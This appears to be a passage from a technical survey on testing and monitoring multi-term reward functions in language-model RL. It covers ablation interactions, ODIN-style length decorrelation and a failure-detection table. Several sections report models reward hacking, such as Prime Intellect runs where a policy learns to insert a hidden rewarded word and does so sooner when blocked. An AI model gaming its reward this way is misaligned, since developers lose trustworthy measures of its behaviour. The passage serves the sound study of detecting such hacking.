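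Some published ablations already contain a small factorial experiment. On a planning benchmark with disguised names, Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 0% with the Actor alone, 20.5% with the Actor and Judge, 0% with the Actor and Editor, and 71% with all three. The interaction between Judge and Editor is $71 - 20.5 - 0 + 0 = +50.5$ points. Interactions can therefore be strongly beneficial, and a developer who tested components one at a time would have discarded the Editor. These success rates are based on the solver's verdicts, which an Actor might exploit. Across all four planning domains, the full system's success rate falls only from 70.8% to 66.3% when the plans must also be faithful to the original task, while that of a model trained on the solver's verdict alone falls from 39.8% to 25.6%.

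If a test leaves out one combination of reward terms, it can be unclear whether the terms interact. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a reward model's score, with and without a length penalty. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was 56% before training, 56% after training on the reward model alone, and 41% after training with their stronger penalty added (95% interval 29% to 52%). The model's stated confidence rose while its accuracy fell. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at about 61%, so a developer tracking only that would have missed the problem. Because Lamparth and colleagues did not train on the length penalty alone, it is impossible to tell whether the damage came from an interaction between the two terms or just from the penalty.

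The held-out measure must also be separate from the training data. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) used a strong verifier to check a small share of GRPO's responses. In its experiments, the measures of hacking and correctness on training responses did not reveal a drift in length, which showed up in response lengths and on held-out questions.

### Measuring again during training

Covariances change as the policy changes, and in the three-action model, measuring them only before and after training would miss the takeover. Repeated checks take little extra compute with GRPO because it already scores groups of responses to each prompt. Some developers filter out groups in which every response passes or every response fails. They should compute the covariances before filtering, because any term's covariance with the pass/fail term is zero in those groups, and removing them exaggerates the average.

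Useful quantities to log include each term's average and its spread within groups, the response length, a trusted held-out score, and the drift from the reference policy, a measure Li and colleagues use to choose an anchor.

The clearest evidence on timing comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement-learning runs, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a weighted sum of two terms. The visible term scored how well a piece of writing followed its instructions. The hidden term paid for including a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. One set of runs asked for a story about an ancient forest and varied the word:

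| Hidden word | Share of responses before training | Steps until half the responses had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Baseline frequency predicted the order in which the hacks emerged, but a low frequency only delayed them. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, though the data don't extend to very low frequencies. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so the baseline sample was probably 640 responses, and "Tuesday" may have appeared in just one of them. In that case, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. A run of this size samples 12,800 responses, so an exploit that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses might never have appeared.

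Another set of runs kept the word "silver" and varied the visible term, which had up to nine checks. When a response had to pass every check to earn anything, the visible score stayed near zero, and half the responses contained "silver" by step 38. With only the easiest check, the visible score was perfect from the start, and the hack reached half the responses by step 47. It took until step 58 when the visible term averaged all nine checks, and until step 77 when it averaged seven. The hack spread fastest when the visible term gave the model little to learn from, as effective weights under GRPO would predict.

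Indirect attempts to block the hack made it appear sooner. Prime Intellect added a check that banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The ban made the visible score harder to raise, and the model began exploiting the hidden term earlier. A prompt telling the model not to write about metals also moved the hack up from step 64 to step 41.

These are small runs with a planted exploit, and the company reports one figure per condition. It also found that the spread of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the point at which half the responses contained the word. This is expected, because a pass/fail term with average $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which always peaks at one half. An alarm triggered by this peak would come too late. The log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, give earlier warning. They rise linearly under steady natural-gradient steps on the term, so a hack that starts at 0.16% has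 reached only 4% after half the steps it needs to reach 50%.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a quantity computed from the starting state before training correctly predicted whether audits would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs. Predictions for 16 of those runs were registered in advance, and 13 of them were correct. The runs lasted only 40 steps and began after hacking had emerged.

### ODIN and enforced decorrelation

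Instead of testing for orthogonality, a developer can train for it. *ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to do this for length. It trains a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$, whose sum has to predict human preferences. Alongside the usual preference loss, it minimises

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|W_Q W_L^\top\big|$$

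where $L$ is the response's length, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights that produce the two scores. The first expression pushes quality to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to absorb it. The second makes the weight vectors perpendicular. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality score.

On test data, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's $\tau$) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy at predicting preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Policies trained on the quality score did better at a given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, according to GPT-4 and a small group of student raters.

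The quality score still favoured longer responses, however. Human raters chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. *ODIN* reports that its quality score agreed with the raters on 82.4% of those pairs and on 45.4% of the pairs where they chose the shorter response. The score therefore favoured the longer response in about $0.66\times0.824 + 0.34\times0.546 = 73\%$ of all pairs, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model. This is probably because the method computes its correlation over a whole batch, so a positive correlation between score and length within prompts can cancel a negative one across prompts.

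Lamparth and colleagues later found the same problem in another method, which fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models on a set of general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. When one of the corrected models selected answers to grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A different correction removes the direction inside the reward model that separates long from short responses to the same prompt. It brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero in all five models and improved results in four.

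That second method also has limits. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a length correction of this kind increased one model's correlation with length from 0.369 to 0.441 when applied to data unlike the data used to fit it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) replaces the straight-line relation between length and reward with a learned curve. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) counts *ODIN* among the methods that typically lack theoretical guarantees. *ODIN* itself notes that the covariance of reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning, even if it was fixed at zero beforehand.

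### Which tests catch which failures

The table applies when the developer has a trusted measure of the true objective and uses it to grade samples, estimate gradients and score runs. "Partly" means the result depends on luck, the length of the run, or whether the readers or the trusted measure can detect the problem.

| Failure | Reference samples | Exchange rates | Best-of-n with readers | Gradients | Factorial runs | Repeated measurement |
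|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses that add up | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Harm that needs two features | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful compromise that wins on the total | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong exchange rates | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Attribute that no term measures | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
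| Easier term takes over | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effective weights shift during training | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Blind spot that all judges share | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Very rare exploit | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes, once it spreads |
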